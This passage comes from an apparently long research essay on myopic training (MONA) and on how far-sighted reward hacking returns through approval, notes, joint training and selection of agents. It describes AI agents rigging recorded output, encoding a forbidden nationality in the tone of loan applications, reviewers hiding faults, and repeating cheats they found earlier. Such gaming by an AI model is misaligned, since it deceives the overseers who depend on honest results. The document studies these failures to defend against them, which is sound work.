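| Predicts the result if the overseer were to finish the task | Rules out plans that the overseer could not carry out |
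| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Misses good actions whose value the overseer cannot see |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee that a trick will pay without mentioning that it is a trick |
| Finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the resulting reward | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a trick unknowingly |
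| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | If the simulator is perfect, the incentives are much the same as in ordinary training |
| Lets the agent finish the task in reality and repeats the calculations of ordinary training | Identical to ordinary training |

The researchers expect the second option to be right in many cases and used it in their main experiments. They left others to test the whole range in a realistic setting.

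The workshop shows how the fraud returns. Suppose the agent still optimizes for one episode, but the owner gives it a bonus for its first action. The bonus can be either the extra real output that the owner predicts or the extra output that the counter later records:

| First action | Reward now | Bonus from predicted real output | Bonus from later recorded output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produce | 10 | 0 | 0 |
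| Build the tool | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Rig the counter | 0 | 0 | 90 |

The agent builds the tool when given the predicted bonus, but when given the recorded one it rigs the counter, which then shows 10 extra units in each of nine later episodes. The agent is as short-sighted as before, but its bonus in the first episode now depends on the later consequences of its action. Ngo's semi-myopia has the same weakness.

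*MONA* demonstrates a subtler case with the loan applications. The researchers gave each rewritten application to a frozen model, one that did not change during training, and used the reward for that model's decision as the approval. The agent learned to write applications that again led to decisions based on nationality, the forbidden attribute, even though it could no longer coordinate with its own later decision. So it is not enough for someone other than the agent to finish the task.

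### Learned approval

In the gridworld, the researchers could calculate perfect approval because they knew the intended policy and every rule. A real overseer would have to learn what to approve of. Heath made a first attempt at this in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (March 2026).

Heath took the figures for ordinary training and perfect approval from results that DeepMind had released, rather than repeating the original training. For learned approval, Heath trained two simple classifiers, one to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behavior and the other to predict whether it would lead to cheating. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

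| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval performed 88 percentage points worse than the one with perfect approval, but short training may explain some or all of the gap. It trained for only 1,536 steps, against about a million for the others, and an agent with perfect approval might also have failed after so little training. Heath also ran most configurations only once. The 0% rate of cheating is weak evidence too, since an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. Longer training could have made the agent either competent or dishonest.

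The design also gives up one of MONA's advantages, which is that MONA was supposed to work even when the overseer could not detect the cheating. To train the second classifier, someone has to label examples of cheating and must therefore already know what the trick looks like.

### Step-by-step approval on longer tasks

The original experiments are still the largest well-documented direct tests of MONA. Newer studies of overseers who judge a language model's work step by step do not limit the model's horizon as MONA does, but they are useful for finding out what an overseer has to know.

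One reason to judge individual steps is that success in a long task can be too rare to learn from. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) analyses tasks with *n* sub-problems, each of which the model solves with probability *p*. If only complete success earns a reward, the ratio of training signal to noise is proportional to p^(n/2). For p = 0.8, this factor is about 0.41 with 8 sub-problems and 0.07 with 24.

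They then trained a small language model on artificial mathematics problems whose answers lay 8, 16 or 24 steps from the given facts. One method rewarded only the final answer. Another used a judge that checked whether each part of the reasoning was logically consistent. Their own method split each attempt into four parts and rewarded each part for its progress along a reference solution. After training, the models solved these shares of the problems:

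| Reward | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Final answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Logical consistency of each part | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Progress along a reference solution | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

On the longer problems, feedback from a judge with a reference solution helped the model much more than feedback on the final answer alone. Feedback from a judge that could assess only whether the reasoning was sound helped less than final-answer feedback at every problem length, presumably because a logically correct step need not lead toward a solution. Fu and colleagues report much smaller differences on ordinary mathematics problems, with success rates of 45.9% for judging progress along a reference solution, 45.1% for judging the reasoning, and 44.1% for the final answer alone.

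This is some evidence against the view that approval always reduces performance. But a reference solution is an unusually strong form of foresight, available only when someone has already solved the problem. An overseer who has one is in a similar position to the workshop owner who knows about the tool.

Approval can also encourage a model to take steps that seem useful without completing the task. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent earned rewards for its results and for good intermediate behavior, such as inspecting the footage. Late in training, its reward for intermediate behavior kept rising while its results got worse. It kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a final edit. Phasing out the intermediate rewards partway through training produced a score of 0.568, about the same as the 0.559 of an agent trained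 on results alone.

*Stop Summation* (2025) describes a similar failure in a reasoning model. The training method added up the rewards of successive steps, and thinking steps tended to score well. The model learned to produce only thinking steps and never solved the problem. A rule that gave most weight to the worst step reduced this behavior. MONA would remove the incentive to prolong an answer, because no step would get credit for later ones. But if the judge scores thinking above a risky attempt at a solution, a model that optimizes one step at a time will still keep producing thinking steps.

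A judge can also be easy to fool within a single step. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a model learned to exploit the automated judge of its replies, for example by stacking several questions in one reply. It used some of the same tricks whether it learned from single replies or whole conversations. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) found that more precise credit assignment, which improves the timing of rewards but not what they measure, did not close the gap between the reward the agents could see and a hidden measure of what the designers wanted.

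### How an overseer's errors add up

Small mistakes in approval can become expensive in a long task. Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, studied agents that plan with an imperfect estimate of future costs, which has the same role as approval in MONA. If the estimate can be wrong by ε, a one-step optimizer can lose an amount proportional to

εγ / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount rate. If the agent counts actual costs for k steps before relying on the estimate, the loss is at most proportional to

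εγ^k / (1 − γ^k).

For γ = 0.99, the factor that multiplies ε is 99 for one step, about 9.5 for ten steps and about 1.5 for fifty.

The proof uses an example that works like a two-lane road. One lane is free, the other charges a toll of 1 per step, and the agent chooses its lane at each step. The true future cost is therefore 0 from the free lane and 1 from the toll lane, where the agent pays once and then leaves. Suppose the overseer estimates slightly more than 0.5 for the free lane and slightly less than 0.5 for the toll lane. Each estimate is off by only slightly more than 0.5, but together they rank the lanes in the wrong order, so the agent takes the toll lane every time and pays about 100 over 100 steps. If the agent counted the next toll itself before consulting the overseer, it would stay in the free lane.

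Sun and colleagues also ran experiments in which the agent learned the estimate from an expert's recorded runs. On four simulated control tasks, including moving a hopping robot and a swimming one, the one-step optimizer learned very little. Agents needed to look ahead for about 20% to 30% of the task to perform well. In a simpler task, driving a car up a hill, one step was enough for good average performance.

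A longer horizon compensates for a poor overseer, but it also gives the agent more room for multi-step reward hacking. If developers keep the horizon at one step, the overseer's errors reduce the agent's performance. There is no loss if the overseer always ranks the actions correctly, but in the worst case the loss grows with both the size of the errors and the length of the task. Nobody seems to have measured this loss for a capable language model on a task of several hundred steps.

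The gridworld tests may also give too favourable an impression, because their noise was random and as likely to favour a good action as a bad one. A human overseer will tend to underrate actions like Move 37 every time they come up, and more training will not average out that error.

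## Whether long work can be cut into short episodes

An overseer has less to foresee when a long project is divided into short pieces, each with a result that someone can check immediately. But more pieces can also give the project more chances to fail. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single mistake ruins the project, it has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps (0.99^100) and about a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000. To have an even chance of completing a million steps, it could make no more than about one error in every 1.4 million steps.

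This assumes that nobody catches any mistakes. If a check after each step caught nine errors in ten and the agent then fixed them, the error rate per step would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps would rise to about 90%. Such a check could happen at every boundary between episodes.

Even without checks, smaller steps can help, though errors can still accumulate. The research group EleutherAI gave GPT-3, an early large language model, arithmetic problems with nested brackets. When the model worked through them one operation at a time, it solved 66% of problems with one level of nesting, 39% with two and 17% with three. When it had to answer directly, it solved 15%, 4% and 2%.

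### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that gets rid of nearly all such errors by voting. The paper tests MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Language models that tried to write out the whole solution in one go did well with up to five or six disks but failed almost every time with more.

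MAKER calls a language model separately for every move, giving it a general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the new position, which go into the next call. Each call is a very short episode with no record of anything before the last move.

The system repeats each call until one answer is k votes ahead of all the others. To find out how reliable this is, suppose that the right answer comes up with probability p and that all the wrong votes go to a single alternative, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If it contains n wrong votes, it contains n + k right ones, and its probability is

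p^(n+k) × (1 − p)^n.

Now turn every right vote in the sequence into a wrong one and every wrong vote into a right one. In this mirror image the wrong answer wins, with probability

p^n × (1 − p)^(n+k).

The original is [p/(1 − p)]^k times as likely as its mirror image, whatever n is. Every sequence that the right answer wins has exactly one such partner, so overall the right answer is [p/(1 − p)]^k times as likely to win as the wrong one. The two probabilities add up to 1, which gives

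P(right answer wins) = 1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k].

For the whole puzzle, we raise this to the power of 1,048,575. With p = 0.99 the results are:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move at one step | Chance of solving the whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Each vote added to the required lead makes an error about 99 times rarer, so a task a hundred times as long needs a lead about one vote larger. At this accuracy, a lead of three takes only slightly more than three calls per move on average, and the calls can run at the same time.

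Meyerson and colleagues ran the system with GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model that made an error in roughly one move in a thousand. At that rate, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of success with k = 3, and the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

Voting works only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. If the right answer to a step came up 40% of the time, requiring a lead of four votes would reduce the chance of choosing it to about 16%. MAKER therefore discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format, since both are signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time. Discarding suspect answers left fewer moves where the first two votes were both wrong, though one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

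The method also depends on cutting the task into very small pieces. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves, two calls would rarely agree on all of them, and at 99% accuracy the expected cost would be about 23,000 times what it is with one move per call.

MAKER leaves open how to divide a task into short episodes. Meyerson and colleagues defined the steps in advance and put a correct strategy in every prompt, to test execution separately from insight. That strategy supplied the foresight, and a short computer program could have followed it just as well. The experiment is therefore very good evidence that accumulating errors need not stop a long chain of short episodes, but it doesn't show whether anyone can find the right episodes for a factory or a research programme.

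### Ten minutes per person

Some of the earliest evidence on splitting up work that is not already divided into parts comes from human programmers. In late 2018, the research organization Ought ran a relay in which each programmer worked on a mathematical programming problem for ten minutes, then passed the code and notes to someone who had never seen the problem. Each problem would have taken one person 20 to 90 minutes. The 103 volunteers worked a total of 48 hours and solved four of the 40 problems they started.

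The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because of an error in one line of code that no player found in ten minutes. Some players were given a ten-page document and only had time to read it. Players got furthest when a predecessor left a clear, self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The volunteers were new to this way of working and spread thinly over many problems, so practice might have improved the results a lot.

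Ought (2020) then tested whether people could judge an argument when each of them saw only one step of it. An expert read a film review and made a true or false claim about it. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and those with quotations, and a second expert added quotations against the smaller claims. Each judge decided whether one step held up, without seeing the review or the other steps. An argument passed only if all its steps did.

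With the most favourable way of combining the judgments, 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones passed. That is better than chance, which is roughly how people performed when they saw a claim without any argument. But Ought chose the settings after seeing the results, and under more ordinary settings only 60% of the claims that passed were true. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

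The failures are more informative than the scores because they show what short quotations can miss. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations, which called the characters "kids" and "brats", seemed convincing, but elsewhere the review described one of them as a college graduate. The evidence against the claim was scattered throughout the review, so no short quotation contained it. In another review, a long paragraph made it clear that the critic admired the film, although no single sentence said so. Ought expected larger trees of argument to help with such cases, but this experiment went only two levels deep.

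Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 to summarize novels in a similar way. The model summarized short sections, then summarized those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the whole book. People could judge its work quickly without having read the book, as a bounded design requires. The summaries were sensible, but they matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of the books.

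GPT-3 was far weaker than current models, so much of that gap may have come from the model rather than the method. But some of it could remain with a better model. Suppose a character leaves a window open in chapter two, and the last chapter reveals that this explains the murder. Someone summarizing chapter two alone has no reason to mention the window, and no later summary can restore it.

### When a team of agents beats one

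In much larger, later experiments with language models, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*) compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. In some teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their results. In others, the agents debated, a coordinator assigned and checked the work, or both. Teams and single agents had the same tools and matched computing budgets. The table gives results for five of the six sets of tasks. The changes are relative, so +80.8% means the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

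| Task | Single agent's success rate | Change with the best kind of team | Change with the worst kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Over all the tasks and kinds of team, the average change was −0.3%. The result depended most on whether parts of the task could proceed separately. In financial analysis, one agent could read the news about a merger while a second studied the company's filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup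 took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. Their messages to each other used up computing budget they needed for thinking.

Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This fits Shah's expectation that structured systems will handle the hardest tasks of the day until single systems replace them. The 45% threshold is a rough rule. The office tasks are an exception to it, and the statistical model behind it explains only about 37% of the variation in performance. However, the same model correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations that Kim and colleagues held back for testing.

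Kim and colleagues estimate that teams needed between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites four earlier studies in which the gains from adding agents levelled off or reversed as the number of agents grew.

The agents in these teams were all ordinary models from 2025 or earlier, trained without a shortened horizon. The experiments therefore measure the performance lost by dividing the work, but not the further loss from using agents that optimize only for their own part, and a bounded design would have both.

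### Coding in many sessions

Software projects now provide a more practical test. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so a project that lasts for days has to be split into sessions, and the model starts each one with no memory of the last. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) treats steady progress across sessions as an open problem. According to a summary in ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025), agents left features half finished, repeated work from earlier sessions, or stopped before the project was complete.

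Anthropic dealt with this by having a first agent turn the description of a product into a list of tasks. A coding agent then worked through the list one feature at a time and left written material for the next session. A 2026 conference talk, which AI Engineer (2026) describes, lists what passes from session to session:

- a list of features, with a flag for each that records whether it passes its tests
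- a file of notes on progress
- a repository in Git, a program that stores every earlier version of the code
- a script that sets up the project

A fresh session can read the notes, choose a feature that doesn't work yet, write the code, run the tests and update the flag. If it breaks something, it can return to an earlier version. The relay programmers also had notes and code, but their only automatic check was on the final answer, so nothing helped the 41 players in the longest chain find which part of their program was wrong.

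In a later version, Anthropic used three agents, a planner, a generator and an evaluator, whose roles are close to those in Drexler's model. Together they built complete web applications over several hours without human intervention. However, a team using this arrangement still has to set the criteria for good work, and human oversight remains important for calibrating the evaluator and checking quality (InfoQ, 2026). In *Long-running Agents*, the engineer Addy Osmani estimates that anyone can build a working version of the basic machinery in an evening with a short script and one data file, and that most of the companies' effort goes into making it secure, recoverable and easy to monitor.

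Long coding projects can at least sometimes proceed as a chain of sessions that share no memory except files. This goes further than the short runs in *Infrathon*, which started from scratch and kept only the best result. But the evidence is mostly engineers' descriptions of systems they got to work, and it doesn't compare a chain with one uninterrupted agent on the same projects. A session can also last for hours and include many actions, so it is a much longer episode than MONA's single step.

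Some of the boundaries may also be temporary. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early as it neared its context limit, so the engineers added context resets to prevent this. It uses this example to show that assumptions about a model's weaknesses can go out of date as models improve. Developers who divide work only because a model's context window is short will have less reason to do so when it gets longer.

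### What a week-long task measures

AI agents can now also do very long tasks in a single run. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures this ability with a "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, in hours of work by a human expert, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. It measures task difficulty and is unrelated to an agent's optimization horizon.

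METR published the latest results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In March, Cotra (2026) estimated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the task length for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours.

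The trend is more certain than the individual figures. Cotra's estimate of 12 hours had an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR's tests had become too easy. METR (2026) noted that it had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. The new set includes longer tasks, but most of its human times are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about human times in the existing data and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that progress from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

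The horizon that developers used in training cannot be inferred from any of these numbers. METR records whether the agent finished the task, and the agent could have learned to do that from a single reward at the end of long projects, from rewards for one step at a time (as the models in *COBALT* did), or by imitating the work of people who were planning ahead. All of these methods could produce the same point on METR's chart. To tell their effects apart, researchers would have to train a version of the same model in each way and give every version the same long tasks.

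The results show more about which kinds of work agents can do without help. METR built its original tasks to be self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check. Agents do worse on work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of the evaluations useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard for an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared estimates based on METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and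 41 times as long as Google's.

Chains of bounded agents would find the same difficulty worse, because a chain needs some judgment of the work's quality at every boundary, while a single agent that is unsure whether it is on the right track can keep working and find out.

### Where the cuts can go

METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that only someone who knows what has already failed can understand. Much useful work falls between these extremes, and the experiments give a fair idea of what makes it easier to cut into short episodes.

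One condition for cutting long work into short episodes is that each piece can be checked on its own. A programmer can test a software feature the day it is written, but the relay players learned whether they were right only when somebody had the final answer.

The other is a stable interface, meaning a short, settled description of all the information one piece of the work requires about the rest. The Towers of Hanoi has a perfect one. The positions of the 20 disks, the strategy and the last move are all the information required for the next call, and the description is the same length after a million moves as after ten. The film reviews had no such interface, because a claim could depend on the tone of a whole paragraph or on a detail elsewhere in the text.

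A late discovery can undermine a division of work that was sound when it was made. Suppose an agent chooses a date format in the second session of a software project, and in the fortieth another agent discovers that the format can't represent dates before 1970, which the customer needs. Thirty-eight sessions of code now depend on the old format. The right response may be to spend three sessions rebuilding code that already works. An agent rewarded for the number of new features that pass their tests in the current session will patch the problem and move on. Somebody has to notice that the format itself is wrong and make the rebuilding a task with its own reward.

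Tacit context is harder to repair, since nobody knows exactly what is missing. METR compares the people who set its human times to new hires, because they lack the earlier conversations and the familiarity with existing code that most professionals rely on. In a chain of fresh sessions, every session is a new hire's first day. Good notes help, but their writer has to guess what a successor will need, much like the summarizer of chapter two. (The notes may also give agents a reason to influence their successors, which is a question of safety rather than skill.)

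Global coherence depends on how the pieces of a work fit together, so it can't be checked one piece at a time. Twenty chapters may each be well written and still contradict one another, and a hundred features can each pass their tests in a program that is unpleasant to use. A final reviewer can look for such faults, but only by taking in the whole work, which dividing it was supposed to make unnecessary. This may not be much of a burden for a program of moderate size, because a current model can read all of it in one session.

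The overhead depends heavily on episode length. Suppose reading the notes and writing new ones takes 7 minutes. A 10-minute turn then leaves 3 minutes for the work, so a problem that one person could solve in an hour takes 20 turns, or 200 minutes. In a four-hour session, the same 7 minutes take up about 3% of the time. If reading alone takes 10 minutes, as it did for some of the relay players, 10-minute turns achieve nothing, however many there are. Voting adds further overhead, about threefold in MAKER's case, and so does conversation among agents.

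Designers who want short episodes for safety therefore cannot make them as short as they like. Each episode has to be several times longer than the handover, and the handover grows with the project unless someone keeps the interfaces small.

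## How far-sighted optimization can re-enter a chain of episodes

A session can affect later episodes by leaving behind notes, code or a half-built factory, and long projects depend on this. These effects alone don't give the agent a long horizon, but the long horizon returns if later results also change the earlier session's reward or the developers' decision about which agent to keep.

### Information and credit

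Agents in later episodes of a chain can use information from earlier ones. The agent in the fortieth session of a software project, for example, reads the notes from the thirty-ninth and runs code from the second. Credit passes back across an episode boundary when an event in a later episode changes the score of an action in an earlier one, and that score then helps determine which behavior survives.

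A recent training method has a separate setting for credit. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, let a language model attempt the same task up to three times. Each attempt starts from the same position, but after a failure the model writes a reflection that it can read in the next attempt. The score of an action is

G = g₀ + γg₁ + γ²g₂,

where g₀ is the reward from the rest of the current attempt, g₁ and g₂ are the rewards from the next two, and γ is a discount rate that applies between attempts. At the default γ of 0.6, a success in the third attempt adds 36% of its value to the score of actions in the first. Setting γ to 0 would remove the later attempts from the score, and the model could still read its old reflections.

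With the credit in place, the agent learned to give up some early success. In Minesweeper, it won 44.1% of the time on its first attempt, compared with 52.0% for the best agent that learned from single attempts. Within three attempts, it won 74.4% of the time, compared with 55.1%. An online shopping task showed the same pattern. The agent seems to have learned to spend its first attempt partly on gathering information, which gives up early success for later gains, as building the tool does in the workshop example. This behavior is benign, and the gain of 19 percentage points over three attempts helps explain why developers want credit to cross the boundary.

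Giving an agent credit for the results of later episodes makes it far-sighted only if its current actions can affect those results. Designers could therefore keep it short-sighted by resetting everything between episodes, but it could then no longer carry out a project that spans them. To allow such projects, they have to preserve information between episodes while blocking credit for later results, and that credit can return in ways that are easy to overlook.

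### A planner that earns its reward from results

In the bounded version of the workshop, the planning service was rewarded on the day it proposed a plan, for how good the plan looked. The owner might instead reward the planner at the end, according to the total on the counter, because results seem like a fairer test. Training would then select plans by their recorded output over all ten episodes. The planner would learn to propose rigging the counter to record 180 units, and the other services would carry out the plan one day at a time for their usual rewards.

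The planner may finish its own work in ten minutes, but its training covers the whole project. Carlsmith points out in *Scheming AIs* that the period over which training pushes a model to optimize can differ from what people would intuitively call the episode. Outcome-dependent approval extends that period in the same way.

Rewarding the planner for accurate forecasts would not fully solve the problem, because the planner would then gain by proposing plans with predictable results, such as rigging the counter to show 20 every day.

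Companies have begun to train AI systems that coordinate others. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes Kimi K2.5, a system from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train the system's orchestrator, which divides a task among up to 100 sub-agents over up to 1,500 steps. Kimi is the only industrial system in the survey whose developers disclose such training. For the next version, K2.6, Moonshot reports up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. These steps all fall within one task, so Kimi does not plan over months. But if a developer rewards an orchestrator for the result of a task, the orchestrator's horizon grows as tasks get longer, even if the training method stays the same.

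### Training the parts together

A chain can consist of separate episodes when people use it and still be one long episode in training. *MemAgent* (2025) describes a model that processes long texts in several conversations, each with its own context, and uses a memory to carry information from one to the next. Training scores the final answer relative to other attempts at the same question and applies that score equally to every conversation that led to it, so a single signal at the end shapes the behavior of the whole chain.

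*MemHarness* (2026) does something similar with an agent that reconstructs memories as it works. A successful run earns 10 points, with up to 0.1 more for correct formatting, and everything the agent wrote during the run shares the credit.

This is a sensible way to teach cooperation, and MemAgent has little opportunity to cheat because a program checks its answers against fixed rules. The workshop is less safe. Its reviewing service normally earns a reward for finding faults, so it has a reason to expose a rigged counter. If the owner trains the planner, the builder and the reviewer together on the ten-episode count, the horizon lengthens and the reviewer earns more by reporting no faults, because it also benefits from a rigged counter.

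### Notes for the next session

How writing notes affects an agent's horizon depends on what earns the reward. If an overseer scores each note at the end of the session by checking it against a record of what happened, the agent has no stake in the next session. But the overseer may not know which facts will matter later. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) points out that a note from an early session may be useful only for answering a much later question.

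Developers can avoid this guesswork by waiting to score a note until the later question has been answered. In *Learning to Remember* (2026), a session that writes to memory earns the average score of the sessions that answer questions in the same run, plus a smaller reward for using its tools correctly. In the Minesweeper experiment, each reflection earns the reward of the next attempt. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) recommends reinforcement learning across episodes to decide which memories to keep or revise. All of these methods select notes by the results of later work that uses them, which may be a single attempt or a whole series of questions.

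Even for its intended purpose, the final score is a rough training signal. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* warns that if every note receives that score, training rewards irrelevant notes and penalizes good ones that accompany a bad one. Training on the score also rewards a note for helping its reader in ways the developers would not want.

The loan experiment in *MONA* is a small example, since the agent's rewritten application is in effect a note to itself for the later decision. One applicant, marked for acceptance in the data, was a Welsh teacher whose income barely exceeded her expenses. The agent with ordinary training wrote that she had a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that the same narrow margin needed careful consideration. The tone of the note conveyed the forbidden information, her nationality. This did not happen when training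 did not reward the note for the later decision.

Some notes are unsafe even when credit is blocked. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave language models records of past cases, with the feedback on each, and then a new request. One customer-service agent, whose records linked refunds to good feedback, offered refunds to people who had not asked for them. Across 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, more than 60% of the time leading models chose actions that had a good record but were bad for users or the business. The models' parameters did not change during the test, so no credit travelled backward, but the models found a way to get a high score in the records and used it immediately.

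Discoveries of this kind can carry over to later episodes. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) ran three models through series of ten word games in which cheating was possible, and let them remember earlier games. The models often needed several games to find the trick, but a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again. Part of this may be because some runs were more prone to cheating from the start. Either way, an agent that cares only about the current episode can still pick up a trick from an earlier one, so designers also have to control what the notes contain. Leaving out the scores might help.

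### Keeping the agent with the best record

Suppose the owner has ten identical workshops, each with its own one-episode agent. Training is imperfect, and by chance one agent spends its first episode building the tool while another spends it rigging the counter. The other eight produce in every episode. After ten episodes, the owner keeps the agent with the highest recorded output and copies it into every workshop.

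The rigger wins with 180 recorded units, ahead of the builder with 135 and the producers with 100. No agent received a reward for anything beyond its current episode, and the rigger received none for the episode in which it rigged the counter. But the owner selected among whole agents by their recorded output over ten episodes, which had much the same effect as training one agent with a ten-episode horizon. An owner who selected by real output would keep the builder, because the rigger made only 90 units.

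Rigging also becomes more likely as the number of candidates grows. If one agent in a hundred would rig its counter, the chance that at least one does so is about 10% among ten agents, 63% among a hundred, and close to 100% among a thousand.

Many of the tests developers use to choose between versions of their systems start afresh each time, so an agent can't gain in one test from what it did in another. But a company that keeps whichever assistant retains the most customers after a year is selecting assistants for their effects over that whole year, even if each conversation was a separate episode in training.

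Some researchers select for long-run effects on purpose. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a system in which agents modify themselves to produce new versions. The system judges a version's potential for further improvement by adding up the performance of its descendants, because the version's own score does not reliably predict that potential. A version can therefore be rated highly for producing good successors even if its own work is mediocre.

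### When selection overrules training

One might expect short-sighted training to eliminate the rigger before the owner can select it, since rigging earns nothing on the day. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested which force wins. In one of their environments, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action, with these rewards:

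| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns an agent 0.5 more reward now but lowers its reward at the next step by 1. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. The researchers set the discount rate to 0, so the agents should have defected. Cooperation counts as a failure here because it means an agent is giving up reward now for reward later.

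Under ordinary training, the agents almost never learned to cooperate. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training. Many agents learn in parallel, and at regular intervals a program replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, then randomly adjusts settings such as the speed of learning. The rewards and the discount rate stayed the same, but large populations often learned to cooperate. Shorter intervals also made cooperation more common by giving the outer loop more chances to select.

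Some populations cooperated even when the outer loop compared rewards from just one step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happens because an agent's present situation reflects its past behavior. A cooperator has probably cooperated before, so it is already benefiting. An agent that switches to defecting gets ahead for one step, but then its own past defections lower its rewards and it falls behind.

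Comparing agents over short periods can still select for long-term investment. In the workshop, an owner who compared output only in the first episode would keep a producer. But in the fifth episode the rigger makes 20 units, the builder 15 and everyone else 10, so an owner who compared only that episode would keep the rigger because of an investment made four episodes earlier.

Far-sighted optimization can re-enter without an outer loop. An agent trained with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs with a discount rate of 0. But the agent needed a contrived starting point to do this, and without it always learned to defect.

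The researchers also built a simple simulation of a news service, in which a system scores points by predicting what users will click. It can raise its score by getting better at predicting or by making recommendations that change users into people who are easier to predict. With population-based training, accuracy improved faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. At the same accuracy, these changes were larger with population-based training than without it, but only for systems that were right more than 60% of the time.

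### Moving agents between environments

To remove this incentive, Krueger and colleagues tried "context swapping", which rotates the agents through copies of the environment. An agent that makes an investment soon moves away, and the next agent gets the benefit. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation almost to its level under ordinary training, though the cooperation rate still reached 20% in some runs with few agents and very short intervals.

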